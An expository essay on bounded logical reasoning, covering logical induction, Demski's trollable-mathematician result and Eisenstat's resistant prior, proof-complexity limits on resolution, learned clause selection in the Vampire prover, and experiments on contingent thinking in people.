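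We measure a trader's performance on day n by valuing its cash and shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent with the theorems released so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

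Suppose the market keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader can sell one share for each digit. It collects 50 cents every time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, so its average profit is 40 cents a share. It can limit its risk by waiting for old bets to settle before it makes new ones. Its profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep making this mistake.

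Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such a market. Each day the program combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and looks for prices at which the supertrader would not trade. Such prices might not exist if traders could change their orders abruptly. For example, suppose a sentence is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price, so it would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices, so that between a price at which the trader buys and one at which it sells, there must be a price at which it does neither.

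Several guarantees follow from the criterion.

- The price of every sentence settles towards a limit, and the limits are coherent. Theorems approach $1, sentences that the prover refutes approach 0, and if A entails B, the limit for A is no higher than the limit for B.
- If a program can efficiently write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if the prover reaches it much later. For example, the market learns that a certain computer program only ever produces outputs in a certain range, without waiting for each output.
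- If the truth values in a sequence look random to every efficient method, prices approach the frequency of truths. For late digits of π, that means a credence of about 0.1 in each "7".

The bettor based her estimate of 0.07 on a frequency of this kind, but a logical inductor would soon do better for numbers as small as hers. By day n, a trader has time to try every possible divisor of n, so as n grows, the price of "n is prime" on day n approaches 1 if n is prime and 0 if it isn't.

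### No deadline for a particular sentence

All of these guarantees concern the long run. Suppose the market prices Maria's sentence A₃ at 90 cents and A₄, "Ann is in", at 50 cents, although A₃ obviously entails A₄. A trader who sells a share in A₃ and buys one in A₄ is certain to gain at least 40 cents. The criterion still allows these prices, because it forbids only unlimited profits and a single opportunity yields a limited one.

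Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we change a logical inductor's prices on the first million days in any way, the result is still a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore price the solution to Moriarty's problem at zero for all of that time, so Watson, who has only seconds, can't rely on it.

A better algorithm could not calculate a deadline for every sentence either. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence of arithmetic, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within 25 cents of its limit. We could wait until that day had passed, then answer "yes" if the price was above 50 cents and "no" otherwise. The answer would be "yes" for every theorem, "no" for every refutable sentence (one whose negation is a theorem), and one or the other for every remaining sentence. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for Peano arithmetic if its axioms are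 consistent, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

This does not rule out deadlines for restricted classes of sentences, or faster learning in practice. But Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and that the known bounds on how fast it learns are poor.

Garrabrant and colleagues also list the ability to "think about what to think about" among the aims that their method fails to meet, and refer to the work of Russell and Wefald and of Hay and colleagues on selecting computations. In the example above, a theorem whose shortest proof has 5,000 characters comes out on day 5,000, regardless of when or whether Watson needs it. Watson would want to work only on the sentence he has been asked about, and to stop once the right choice was clear. A logical inductor could provide the probabilities needed to decide which computations to run, but would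 need a separate method for making that decision.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, 2023) applies the idea of learning from a record directly to choices. Its agent faces one decision problem after another, including bets on digits of π. The agent considers hypotheses about what to do. It has to test every efficiently computable one infinitely often, and follow those whose predictions of high rewards prove accurate. Because the theory concerns an endless series of decisions, it doesn't help with a single choice that has to be right by a deadline.

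### Moving a credence with true theorems

One might prefer to keep standard Bayesian updating, and have the agent conditionalise on each theorem as she learns it. Demski shows in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that this leaves her open to manipulation by someone who tells her only truths. The version below, whose proof he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, makes these assumptions:

- A program can compute the agent's credence in any sentence of Peano arithmetic.
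- Her credences obey the probability axioms as far as "and", "or" and "not" are concerned.
- She gives no theorem a credence of 0.
- When she sees a proof of a theorem, she conditionalises on the theorem.
- Someone else, the "troll", chooses which theorems she sees and in what order.

Let x be a sentence that she has neither proved nor refuted, and to which she gives a credence between 0 and 1. The troll first looks for a theorem t such that P(t | x) ≤ ½. There must be one. Otherwise she would give every theorem a probability above ½ given x, and every refutable sentence a probability below ½, because its negation is a theorem. Checking her credences would then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

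The troll now shows her a proof of "if x then t", which is a theorem whether or not x is true, because t is a theorem. Suppose her credence in x is 0.5 and P(t | x) is also 0.5. She then gives 0.25 to "x and t" and 0.25 to "x and not-t". The proof rules out "x and not-t" and leaves not-x at 0.5. After rescaling, her credence in x is 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, so the odds on x have halved.

To raise her credence, the troll applies the same method to not-x. He finds a theorem s with P(s | not-x) ≤ ½ and proves "if not-x then s". If each theorem exactly halves or doubles the odds, a cycle looks like this:

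| Theorem shown | Odds on x | Credence in x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 1 | 0.50 |
| If x then t₁ | 1 : 2 | 0.33 |
| If x then t₂ | 1 : 4 | 0.20 |
| If x then t₃ | 1 : 8 | 0.11 |
| If not-x then s₁ | 1 : 4 | 0.20 |
| If not-x then s₂ | 1 : 2 | 0.33 |
| If not-x then s₃ | 1 : 1 | 0.50 |

Three more theorems of the second type would raise her credence to 0.89. The troll can then lower it again, because her new credences still satisfy the assumptions and he can always find another suitable theorem. The order of Watson's attention shifts affects his credence only if he stops early or forgets something, but here the order can matter indefinitely because arithmetic has infinitely many theorems.

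The axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, implies the Banach–Tarski paradox: one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Demski suggests that learning about the paradox may reduce someone's belief in the axiom. This reaction seems sensible when a person comes across the paradox in the ordinary way, but it becomes a weakness when somebody else chooses which consequences she sees.

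The agent in the proof is better at logic than any person, because she sees every connection that depends only on "and", "or" and "not". Demski also proved a version for an agent who updates on the fact that a theorem is provable and who obeys a logic of provability called GLS. He later described GLS as a highly questionable model of bounded rationality in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*. His doubts don't apply to the version above, since it doesn't use GLS.

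The troll can also use theorems that lower the odds by less than half, as Demski explains in *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*. If each theorem lowers them by 10 per cent, 22 theorems are enough to cut them to about a tenth of their original value.

A logical inductor avoids endless swings of this kind. If the price of x kept moving between 11 and 89 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share when the price was low and sell it when the price was high, making up to 78 cents a cycle and never risking more than the price of a share. Since the criterion rules out such profits, the price must settle, whatever order the prover uses. This stability requires giving up the simple rule of conditionalising one fixed probability function on each new theorem.

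### A prior that resists

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's method for limiting the troll while keeping Bayesian updating. The agent starts from a distribution μ that gives every sentence some positive probability. She imagines that nature draws sentences from μ one after another and discards any that contradict the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Her credence in a sentence x is the probability that x is among the sentences kept.

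She treats the theorems she sees as the start of the sequence. When the fifth one is t, she conditionalises on "the fifth sentence drawn was t", not just on t. Suppose μ gives x a probability of 0.02 and not-x a probability of 0.03. As long as nothing she has seen settles x, the next draw has at least a 2 per cent chance of being x and at least a 3 per cent chance of being not-x, so her credence in x stays between 0.02 and 0.97. In the cycle above, five halvings of her odds would take her credence from 0.5 to 0.03. A sixth would take it below 0.02, so no theorem can then halve her odds again.

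Her credence in x also converges. She expects x or not-x to come up within about 20 draws on average, so a new theorem can affect her credence in x only if it concerns sentences that might well come up before then. There are only finitely many such sentences, apart from a negligible remainder. Eventually she has seen every relation between them that she will ever see, and later theorems make almost no difference. Her final credences depend on which theorems she eventually sees, but not on their order.

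The limits are loose, though. The probabilities in μ add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have more than 0.01 each. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objected that a troll could therefore still temporarily move the agent's credence in almost any sentence to nearly any value between 0 and 1. Another asked what we can learn about an unproved sentence from the agent's beliefs if somebody can move them so freely in the meantime.

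The agent also gives up some accuracy. Until she has seen the relevant theorems, she respects only the rules for "and", "or" and "not", so she may treat as possible combinations of sentences that a short proof in arithmetic would exclude. She expects nature to settle every sentence eventually, although Peano arithmetic leaves some undecided. Eisenstat's construction does not guarantee that she will learn patterns such as the frequency of 7s in π. After describing the construction, Demski still called logical induction the "gold standard" for logical uncertainty.

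### Who chose the theorems

A remark Demski heard in a discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests that the agent's mistake is to update on a piece of information without considering how it reached her.

A pit of coloured balls is equally likely to be 80 per cent red or 20 per cent red. If three balls drawn at random are all red, the odds are 64 to 1 that the pit is mostly red. If a friend picks the balls and always picks red ones, the same three balls are no evidence, because he could have found them in either case.

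The bettor can run into the same problem with her number. There are 168 primes below 1,000, and a number below a million can have at most seven different prime factors, since the product of the eight smallest primes is more than nine million. At least 161 of the 168 primes therefore don't divide her number, so someone selling her a ticket could truthfully show her 161 failed divisions whether or not it was prime. If she had tried the first 161 primes in order herself and none had divided it, she should be almost certain that the number was prime. If the seller chose them and would have shown her 161 in any case, her credence should stay near 0.07, and she should ask about the seven he left out.

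An agent facing a troll should therefore conditionalise on "he chose to show me this theorem" and not just on the theorem. If she expects him to produce evidence against x whether or not x is true, more of it should barely change her credence in x. Demski wrote that he had not found a good way to model this. Eisenstat's agent doesn't take the troll's choice into account, and after a hundred theorems that all count against x, she still expects the next one to be a random draw from μ. Predicting the troll may not be enough to prevent manipulation, since Demski's follow-up sketches a result that suggests manipulation is fairly easy and rules out some ways of avoiding it.

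He worried less about trolls than about reasoners who mislead themselves. Every bounded agent chooses which consequences to examine, and rarely at random. A mathematician who distrusts a conjecture may spend her time on its strangest implications. She can find one after another, all correctly proved, and grow more confident that the conjecture is false, even if she would have found just as many strange implications of a true one. If she had decided beforehand which consequences to check, as the bettor did by going through the primes in order, she could have taken the results at face value.

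## How the choice of focus decides which questions can be settled

A bounded agent's choice of what to examine also limits what she can prove before her time runs out. We can make this limit precise with proof theory, the mathematical study of proofs, by fixing the rules of inference and counting the steps that each line of reasoning takes.

### A proof in nine clauses

Much of this research uses a system with one main rule, called resolution. The rule works on clauses, the lists of alternatives that Horvitz and Klein's program also uses. When one clause contains p and another contains not-p, the rule joins everything else in the two clauses into a new clause. For example, "p or q" and "not-p or r" give "q or r". To prove a conclusion, we again add its negation to the premises, and then derive the empty clause, which can't be true because it has no alternatives. This derivation is called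 a refutation. Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, measure a refutation's length by counting its clauses, including those it starts from.

Maria's conclusion that Ann is in has a refutation of length nine. Let a, b, c and d stand for the claims that Ann, Bob, Cal and Dee, respectively, are in.

| Line | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a or b | premise |
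| 2 | not-b or not-c | premise |
| 3 | c or d | premise |
| 4 | not-d | premise |
| 5 | not-a | negation of the conclusion |
| 6 | c | lines 3 and 4 |
| 7 | not-b | lines 2 and 6 |
| 8 | a | lines 1 and 7 |
| 9 | (empty) | lines 5 and 8 |

Suppose Maria has time for exactly four inferences, and also knows that Eve or Fay is in and that Fay or Gus is out. If she uses one inference to combine those two facts, she can't finish the proof about Ann. Whether she finishes depends only on her focus, because her information, rules and time are the same either way.

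### Ideas that the premises don't contain

Some problems need a sentence that is much harder to find than "Cal is in". The pigeonhole principle states that n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes with at most one pigeon in each. To test it by resolution, we write its negation as clauses. One clause for each pigeon states that it is in some hole, and one for each hole and pair of pigeons states that they are not both in that hole. Three pigeons and two holes need 9 clauses, and 101 pigeons and 100 holes need 505,101.

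Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution refutations of these formulas must be exponentially large. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) gives the lower bound on their size as 2^Ω(n), which means that the minimum size grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed multiple of n. According to *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds*, a trivial refutation has length 2ⁿ times a fixed power of n, and Haken's theorem implies that this is almost the best possible.

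Stephen Cook had already found a way around this in 1976. With four pigeons in three holes, his method removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the removed hole, it moves to the hole the removed pigeon left. Three pigeons now occupy two holes, still with at most one in each. Repeating this puts two pigeons in one hole, which is an immediate contradiction.

Cook's proof expresses this with new sentences. For each remaining pigeon and hole, it defines a sentence that is true exactly when

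- the pigeon was in that hole already, or
- the pigeon was in the removed hole and the removed pigeon was in that hole.

Resolution alone can't do this, because it can only derive clauses built from the original sentences. Extended resolution adds a rule for introducing definitions. Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, give an exact formula for the number of clauses that Cook's proof adds. They also found a shorter proof, which keeps his definitions, states "at most one pigeon per hole" more economically and uses a stronger proof format. Their formulas give these figures:

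| Holes | Clauses in Cook's proof | Clauses in the shorter proof | 2ⁿ, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,685 | 2,092 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 49,420 | 18,307 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 26,169,100 | 2,456,527 | about 10³⁰ |

Grosof and colleagues also ran two leading programs, CaDiCaL and Kissat, on the same formulas for up to ten minutes each. These programs essentially search only for resolution proofs here, and their proofs grew exponentially in length. For more than ten holes, their proofs were far longer than either proof in the table.

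The pigeonhole formulas also show how much work Elga and Rayo's rule for thinking does not count. The rule treats combining what one has learned as effortless, so an agent with a capacity of two would need at most about a million shifts of attention for 100 holes, and the number grows only as a fixed power of n. In resolution, every step of combining information counts towards the length of the proof.

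George Boolos found a more extreme example in 1987, in *A Curious Inference*. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, tested automated provers on it. It has five premises about a function f and a property D, which are easier to read with numbers in place of Boolos's symbols:

1. f(x, 1) = 2.
2. f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2.
3. f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y)).
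4. The number 1 has D.
5. If x has D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. We could start from 1 and apply premise 5 until we reach f(5, 5), but the function grows extremely fast. f(1, y) is 2y, f(2, y) is 2 to the power y, and f(3, y) is a tower of y twos, each the exponent of the one below. f(4, 4) is already a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is much larger. Boolos showed that a first-order proof in a cut-free system, which has no rule for introducing lemmas, needs a number of steps comparable to f(5, 5), far too many to write out. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) adds that a rule for lemmas wouldn't help, because the lemma we need is about all properties and first-order logic can't express it.

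Second-order logic can quantify over properties, and the proof then fits in a few lines. A property is inductive if 1 has it and x + 1 has it whenever x does. A number is reachable if it has every inductive property.

1. The number 1 is reachable, and if x is reachable, so is x + 1. So 5 is reachable.
2. Call row x good if "f(x, y) is reachable" is an inductive property of y. Row 1 is good, because f(1, 1) is 2 and each later value in the row is two more than the one before.
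3. If row x is good, so is row x + 1. Its first value is 2. If f(x + 1, y) is reachable, it has every inductive property, including the one that makes row x good. So f(x, f(x + 1, y)) is reachable, and by premise 3 this is the next value in row x + 1.
4. Using step 3 four times shows that row 5 is good. Since 5 is reachable, f(5, 5) is reachable too.
5. By premises 4 and 5, D is inductive, so f(5, 5) has D.

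Benzmüller and colleagues found that no current prover for higher-order logic, which includes second-order logic, could solve the problem unaided. They then supplied two definitions, one for "inductive" and one for "f(x, y) is reachable", and set a 300-second limit. The prover E found a proof in 13.8 seconds, Zipperposition in 85.7 and Leo-III in 231. When they merged the two definitions into one, E found a proof in 0.2 seconds, but the other provers failed. The successful provers found the lemmas themselves. In 2026, *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* still describes a person supplying the definition.

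Haken's theorem and Cook's proof concern different rules, not just different choices of focus, since extended resolution is a stronger system than resolution. But even when the rules allow definitions, a reasoner has to think of a useful one, and if she introduces none, Haken's bound still applies to her. Boolos's problem is a better test of focus, because higher-order logic already lets a prover construct the property "reachable". The provers failed because they didn't search for it. Benzmüller and colleagues explain that the provers' designers have concentrated on cut-free search, which makes the provers robust but excludes some short proofs.

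Akerlof's agents can't store a conclusion if they lack the concept for it, and these examples show how much a missing concept can hinder inference. Any model that treats attention as picking from a list of sentences is also incomplete, because solving Boolos's problem requires thinking of a property that nobody has listed.

### Clauses on a blackboard

A reasoner with the right idea also needs room to store her intermediate results. *Understanding Space in Proof Complexity* (Ben-Sasson and Nordström, 2010) describes a proof as a series of steps at a blackboard. At each step, the reasoner may copy a premise onto the board, erase a clause, or write a new clause that follows from those currently there. The space of the proof is the largest number of clauses on the board at any one time.

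Maria's refutation has a space of three. She copies "c or d" and "not-d", writes "c", and erases the first two. She then copies "not-b or not-c", writes "not-b", and continues in the same way. No proof that combines two clauses can use less space, because both premises have to be on the board when she writes the conclusion.

Space is a formal counterpart of capacity, but it limits what a reasoner retains as well as how many sentences can be salient at once. Watson keeps the logical information he has gained when his attention moves on, whereas a reasoner at the blackboard who erases a conclusion has to derive it again before she can use it. Only the original premises remain available without derivation.

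Deriving results again can take a lot of work. Suppose a proof has twenty lemmas, and each is needed twice in the proof of the next. If the reasoner erases every lemma as soon as she has used it, she has to prove the first one 2¹⁹ times, more than half a million, whereas she would prove each lemma only once if she could keep them.

A cleverer proof might avoid the repetition in this example, but Ben-Sasson and Nordström prove that for some formulas no proof can. One of their theorems concerns formulas of size n that a reasoner can refute with a small, fixed amount of space. If she has space for s clauses, where s is at most about √n, the shortest refutation has a length proportional to (n/s)². For a formula of size 10,000, reducing the space from 100 clauses to 10 increases that length from about 10,000 to about a million, ignoring constant factors.

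Another theorem establishes a far steeper trade-off. With space proportional to n, these formulas have refutations of length proportional to n. Space proportional to n/log n is still enough for a refutation, but every refutation within that space has length at least e to some fixed power of n. By comparison, Watson needed seven shifts instead of four when his capacity fell from three to two.

As long as each line on the board is a clause, the exponential bound would hold even if the reasoner could infer anything that follows from the board in a single step. Better logical insight can't make up for a lack of memory. The theorem doesn't apply to Akerlof's Mr. Green, who can store any number of conclusions.

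Ben-Sasson and Nordström prove these results using a game played with pebbles on a diagram of a calculation. Placing a pebble on a point represents storing a partial result, and removing it represents deleting that result. A player can place a pebble on a point only when the results it depends on are available. Earlier researchers had found diagrams on which a player with few pebbles needs an enormous number of moves. Ben-Sasson and Nordström turned such diagrams into formulas and showed that any refutation of these formulas can be converted into a way of playing the game. The number of moves is similar to the length of the refutation, and the number of pebbles is at most proportional to the memory it uses. A refutation therefore can't both be short and use little memory, because it would let a player finish the game with too few pebbles and moves.

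The theorems concern the most economical proofs possible in principle. A typical program produces nothing like them and often uses far more memory than the theoretical minimum. The consequences for real programs were still an open question when the paper was written.

### Short proofs that are hard to find

Cook's proof is easy to check once found, but a search may miss a short resolution proof even when one exists. Resolution is automatizable if some search method can always produce a refutation in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of r + s, where r is the size of the formula and s is the length of its shortest refutation.

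Atserias and Müller prove that resolution is not automatizable unless P = NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe some problems in NP are not in P. Finding a nearly shortest resolution proof is NP-hard, meaning a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP.

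The proof starts from a standard hard problem, which is to decide whether any assignment of "true" and "false" satisfies every clause in a formula F, with at most three alternatives in each clause. Atserias and Müller give a quick way to convert F into another formula G, of size r, such that:

- if some assignment satisfies F, then G has a refutation shorter than r^c, where c is close to 1;
- if no assignment satisfies F, then every refutation of G is longer than 2 to the power r^(1/d), where d is close to 2.

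Suppose we had the ideal search method. We could run it on G for as long as it would need to find a short refutation. Some assignment would satisfy F exactly when the method found one in that time, so we would have solved the hard problem in polynomial time.

Roughly, G encodes the claim that F has a refutation of a certain length. If we know an assignment that satisfies F, we can refute this claim by going through the supposed refutation line by line. Each line must contain an alternative that the assignment makes true, but the last line is empty. If no assignment satisfies F, we can't use this method, and Atserias and Müller show that resolution then takes exponentially many steps to refute G.

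The theorem applies to any policy for allocating attention, designed or learned, that chooses each resolution step in polynomial time. If P and NP differ, then for every such policy and every polynomial time limit, some formulas have refutations that the policy won't find in time, even though the limit grows with the length of the shortest refutation. This includes policies that rank steps by the value of computation, if they can calculate those values in polynomial time. The theorem doesn't identify a single class of formulas that defeats every policy, so two reasoners with different policies may each find proofs that the other misses.

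The theorem does not rule out methods that are slow but still faster than exhaustive search. Atserias and Müller describe one that looks first for refutations in which every clause is short. If a formula has n variables, at most three alternatives per clause and a refutation that isn't too long, this method takes roughly 2^√n time, whereas a complete search through all assignments takes about 2ⁿ. It also remains open whether a reasoner could do better by answering with proofs in a stronger system than resolution.

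### Which clause an automated prover takes next

First-order provers must choose a focus thousands of times in a single search. Most of the leading provers use the given-clause loop, which Suda (2025) describes in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*.

1. The prover negates the conjecture and converts it and the axioms into clauses. These form the passive set. The active set is empty.
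2. It selects one passive clause and moves it to the active set.
3. It draws every inference that uses the selected clause, either alone or together with other active clauses.
4. It adds the conclusions to the passive set, leaving out those it can recognise as redundant.
5. It returns to step 2, unless it has derived the empty clause, the passive set is empty or time has run out.

The selection in step 2 is the prover's counterpart of an attention shift. Two simple, common rules are to select older clauses first and to select clauses with fewer symbols first. Vampire, one of the strongest provers, alternates between them by default.

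In Maria's problem, a prover that always selects the shortest clause, and the oldest when there is a tie, derives the empty clause after eight selections. No rule could do better, because the shortest refutation has nine clauses and the prover has to select all of them except the empty one. A prover that always selects the oldest clause and deletes nothing needs ten or eleven selections, depending on how it orders clauses derived in the same round. The gap is small here, but a real prover can generate millions of clauses within seconds, and nearly all of them may be useless.

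A perfect rule would select only clauses that end up in the proof. Suda points out that such a rule must be intractable, since it would practically eliminate the search. A better rule that takes longer to apply may leave less time for inferences. He therefore built a neural network that scores clauses quickly, and trained it on Vampire's successful searches. For each moment in those searches, the training raised the scores of waiting clauses that later appeared in the proof relative to the other waiting clauses.

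Suda tested the guided prover on TPTP, a library of problems collected over several decades. He trained the network on 15,000 problems and set aside 4,477. With about 10 seconds per problem, the best version of the guided prover solved 20 per cent more of the unseen problems than Vampire's default strategy, although the network used about a third of the computing budget. On problems that both provers could solve, a slightly weaker version needed 5.5 times fewer selections on average. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the network's effect, because Suda also switched off a feature that discards clauses the prover is unlikely to reach in time.

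In *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026) extended the test to problems exported from three proof assistants, which are programs that help people write and check formal proofs. Each prover had about 12 seconds per problem.

| Source of problems | Number of problems | Solved with the default rule | Solved with the learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizar | 5,000 | 1,543 | 3,101 |
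| Isabelle | 5,000 | 2,178 | 2,715 |
| Coq | 5,000 | 399 | 772 |
| TPTP | 15,500 | 8,511 | 10,864 |

The first three rows cover problems the network had not seen in training, while the TPTP figures include its training problems. For Mizar and Coq, the learned rule roughly doubled the number of problems the prover could settle in the same time.

Chvalovský and colleagues also tested whether good clause selection can compensate for wasteful rules of inference. Vampire normally restricts its inferences to avoid producing too many clauses. Without these restrictions, its success rate on TPTP fell from 55.3 to 40.4 per cent. A learned selection rule raised the rate to 61.3 per cent for the unrestricted version and 70.3 per cent for the normal version. The choice of clause mattered more in this experiment than the restrictions on inference, since the unrestricted version with learned selection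 solved more problems than the normal version with ordinary selection.

The learned rules were also narrow. A network trained on one set of problems generally made the prover worse than its default on the others. The one exception was a network trained on TPTP, which helped with the Mizar problems. But TPTP contains some problems from Mizar, and the advantage disappeared without them. Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the networks mostly learned how each source writes its problems in logic, and less about how to prove things in general. A single network trained on all four sets for 17 days did nearly as well as the four specialised ones, but this doesn't show that it would work on problems from a fifth source.

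Provers often run a schedule of strategies with different rules and settings, so that one may succeed where another fails. This can achieve some of the same gains as learned selection. After 20 days of searching for good strategies, the best schedule that included learned selection covered 4.1 per cent more TPTP problems than the best one without it. The advantage was larger when time was short. At the 12-second mark, 76.1 per cent of problems were solved with learned selection, compared with 67.8 per cent without it.

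Attempts to improve clause selection go back much further. Otter, an older prover, let users set how often it chose the oldest clause and how often the lightest. Stephan Schulz's early work used successful proofs to improve selection, and the ENIGMA system later revived the idea with the prover E. Chvalovský and colleagues report that ENIGMA and related methods solved about 75 per cent of the Mizar problems in a large evaluation. Suda believes that his work was the first published case in which learned selection made a substantial difference on a collection as varied as TPTP.

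### How a prover's search differs from a person's

The theorems about proof length and search concern the worst case. The strongest results use artificial formulas, and few people will need to decide whether a formula about refutations has a short refutation. Ben-Sasson and Nordström note that programs based on resolution have had impressive practical success. A policy that fails on some formulas can still work very well on the problems a particular reasoner meets, as the specialised networks did on their own sources.

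The experiments with Vampire measure typical performance, but Vampire is a very unusual reasoner. Its active set has no small fixed capacity, so a selected clause normally stays available for later inferences, whereas a person would soon lose track of most selected clauses. Vampire is also given its question from outside and doesn't use the answer to make a decision, so it has no basis for stopping when the answer no longer matters.

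It also doesn't follow a plan. Suda gives each clause a score that stays the same throughout the search, and he observes that other leading provers also mostly ignore how the search has gone so far. One reason may be speed, since a prover whose scores changed would have to keep re-sorting an enormous list. A person usually changes her priorities as she works. Once Maria has established that Cal is in, she has a new reason to think about the rule that connects Cal with Bob, but in Suda's design that rule's score would stay the same.

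## What experiments show about attention and deduction in people

A person who misses a conclusion usually leaves only a wrong answer, whereas an automated prover can list every clause it selected during a failed search. The person's wrong answer can have several causes. If she overlooked the fact that mattered, pointing it out should help. If she attended to it but reasoned badly, a reminder should make little difference. If she decided that further thought wasn't worth the effort, she should do better when more money is at stake.

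Economists have tested some of these remedies with puzzles in which participants know every rule and number they need. The right choice usually depends on what follows in one contingency, or one way things might turn out. Niederle and Vespa, who surveyed these experiments, call the typical mistake a failure of contingent thinking.

### A vote that matters in only one case

*Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa, 2012) reports an experiment in which a computer draws a ball from a jar of ten red and blue balls. The participant knows how many balls of each colour the jar contains but doesn't see the one drawn. She votes for Red or Blue along with two computerised voters that do see it, and earns $2 if the majority names the right colour. She also knows the rule the computerised voters follow. If the ball is red, both vote Red. If it is blue, each votes Blue with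 a stated probability and otherwise votes Red.

| Ball | Computers' votes | If she votes Red | If she votes Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | both Red | $2 | $2 |
| Blue | both Red | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | one Red, one Blue | 0 | $2 |
| Blue | both Blue | $2 | $2 |

Her vote makes a difference only if the computers disagree, and they disagree only if the ball is blue. She should therefore vote Blue even if nine of the ten balls are red. She can see this without calculating any probabilities.

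Most participants didn't find the right strategy. They played 45 rounds with different jars and probabilities, and in some rounds the two colours swapped roles. By round 40, 47 per cent of the 58 people who saw the result of each round had settled on the right strategy, compared with 19 per cent of the 60 who received no feedback. Most of the others voted for the more common colour in the jar, for the colour the computers were more likely to choose, or for a mixture of the two. The published version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014), reports that between 50 and 80 per cent chose wrongly, depending on feedback.

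Esponda and Vespa then asked two questions that drew attention to the missing steps. One asked how likely the ball was to be blue if the computers disagreed. The other asked whether the participant's vote could change the majority's colour if the ball was red. Neither question had a statistically significant effect on voting. Of the 76 people who were still voting wrongly, 38 answered the question about disagreement correctly, but only one of them then began to vote correctly. For the question about the majority, 62 answered correctly and five began to vote correctly.

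These participants had just stated a fact that they needed, so they must have paid it some attention. They may have failed to combine it with the other facts or to use it when they voted. A full written explanation helped more, raising the share of correct voters from 28 to 57 per cent in the group without feedback. But the setup in the next round matched the example in the explanation, and many people who got that round right made a mistake once the colours were swapped.

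Another 58 people saw the computers' votes before casting their own. Around 80 per cent learned to vote Blue when the computers disagreed. The same people then advised someone who would have to vote without seeing the computers' votes, and only 21 per cent gave the right advice. They could infer "the ball is blue" from "the computers disagreed", but most didn't do so when they had to suppose the disagreement instead of seeing it. Klassen and colleagues' logic measures difficulty by nested suppositions, and even one supposition can apparently be a serious obstacle for people.

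The problem also appeared in a third version, with 61 participants, in which the computers' votes had nothing to do with the ball's colour. The participant won if at least one of the three votes matched that colour. The computers never both voted Blue, so at least one always voted Red, and the participant could guarantee a win by voting Blue. By round 40, only 36 per cent had settled on voting Blue.

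### Asking about the case that matters

In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa (2023) tested a different remedy on five well-known problems. In their new election problem, a participant and two computers vote on the color of a ball drawn from a jar of seven white balls and three black ones. Both computers vote White if the ball is white, and they split if it is black. The participant wins $5 if the majority is right. Her vote changes the majority only when the computers split, which happens only when the ball is black, so she should vote Black.

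One group faced the problem in this standard form. Another group faced a contingent form, which stated what they would receive in the cases where their choice made no difference and asked them to commit to a choice for the remaining case. They committed before learning anything about the outcome, so the two forms gave the same information and the same payoffs. The other four problems followed the same plan:

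| Problem | Mistake or inconsistency | Standard form | Contingent form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | voting for the colour that can't help | 84.8% | 46.0% |
| Auction | bidding high enough to win when losing would pay more | 32.3% | 12.9% |
| Ellsberg's urn | changing one's choice when a payoff shared by both bets changes | 57.7% | 27.8% |
| Allais, common ratio | changing one's choice when only the chance that it matters changes | 50.0% | 25.4% |
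| Allais, common consequence | the same inconsistency as with Ellsberg's urn, but with known probabilities | 19.1% | 28.6% |

The contingent form roughly halved the mistakes in four problems. The increase in the fifth was not statistically significant.

Economists usually attribute the Ellsberg and Allais results to unusual preferences, such as a dislike of unknown probabilities. But a preference about outcomes should appear in both forms of the problem, since the outcomes are the same. In the election, preferring more money to less could not justify voting White.

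A further 131 people answered both forms of every problem, starting with the standard ones. On the election problem, 42 per cent were wrong in the standard form and right in the contingent form, while only 3.8 per cent did the reverse. The 42 per cent are a good real-life match for an access table, because the same person, with the same information, chose differently when the question made a different case salient. Another 36.6 per cent were wrong both times. The contingent form had asked them directly about the case that mattered, so overlooking it is a poor explanation of their mistake.

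Esponda and Vespa also reversed the order, giving 101 people the contingent form first. Between 21 and 69 per cent of them, depending on the problem, still answered the two forms differently.

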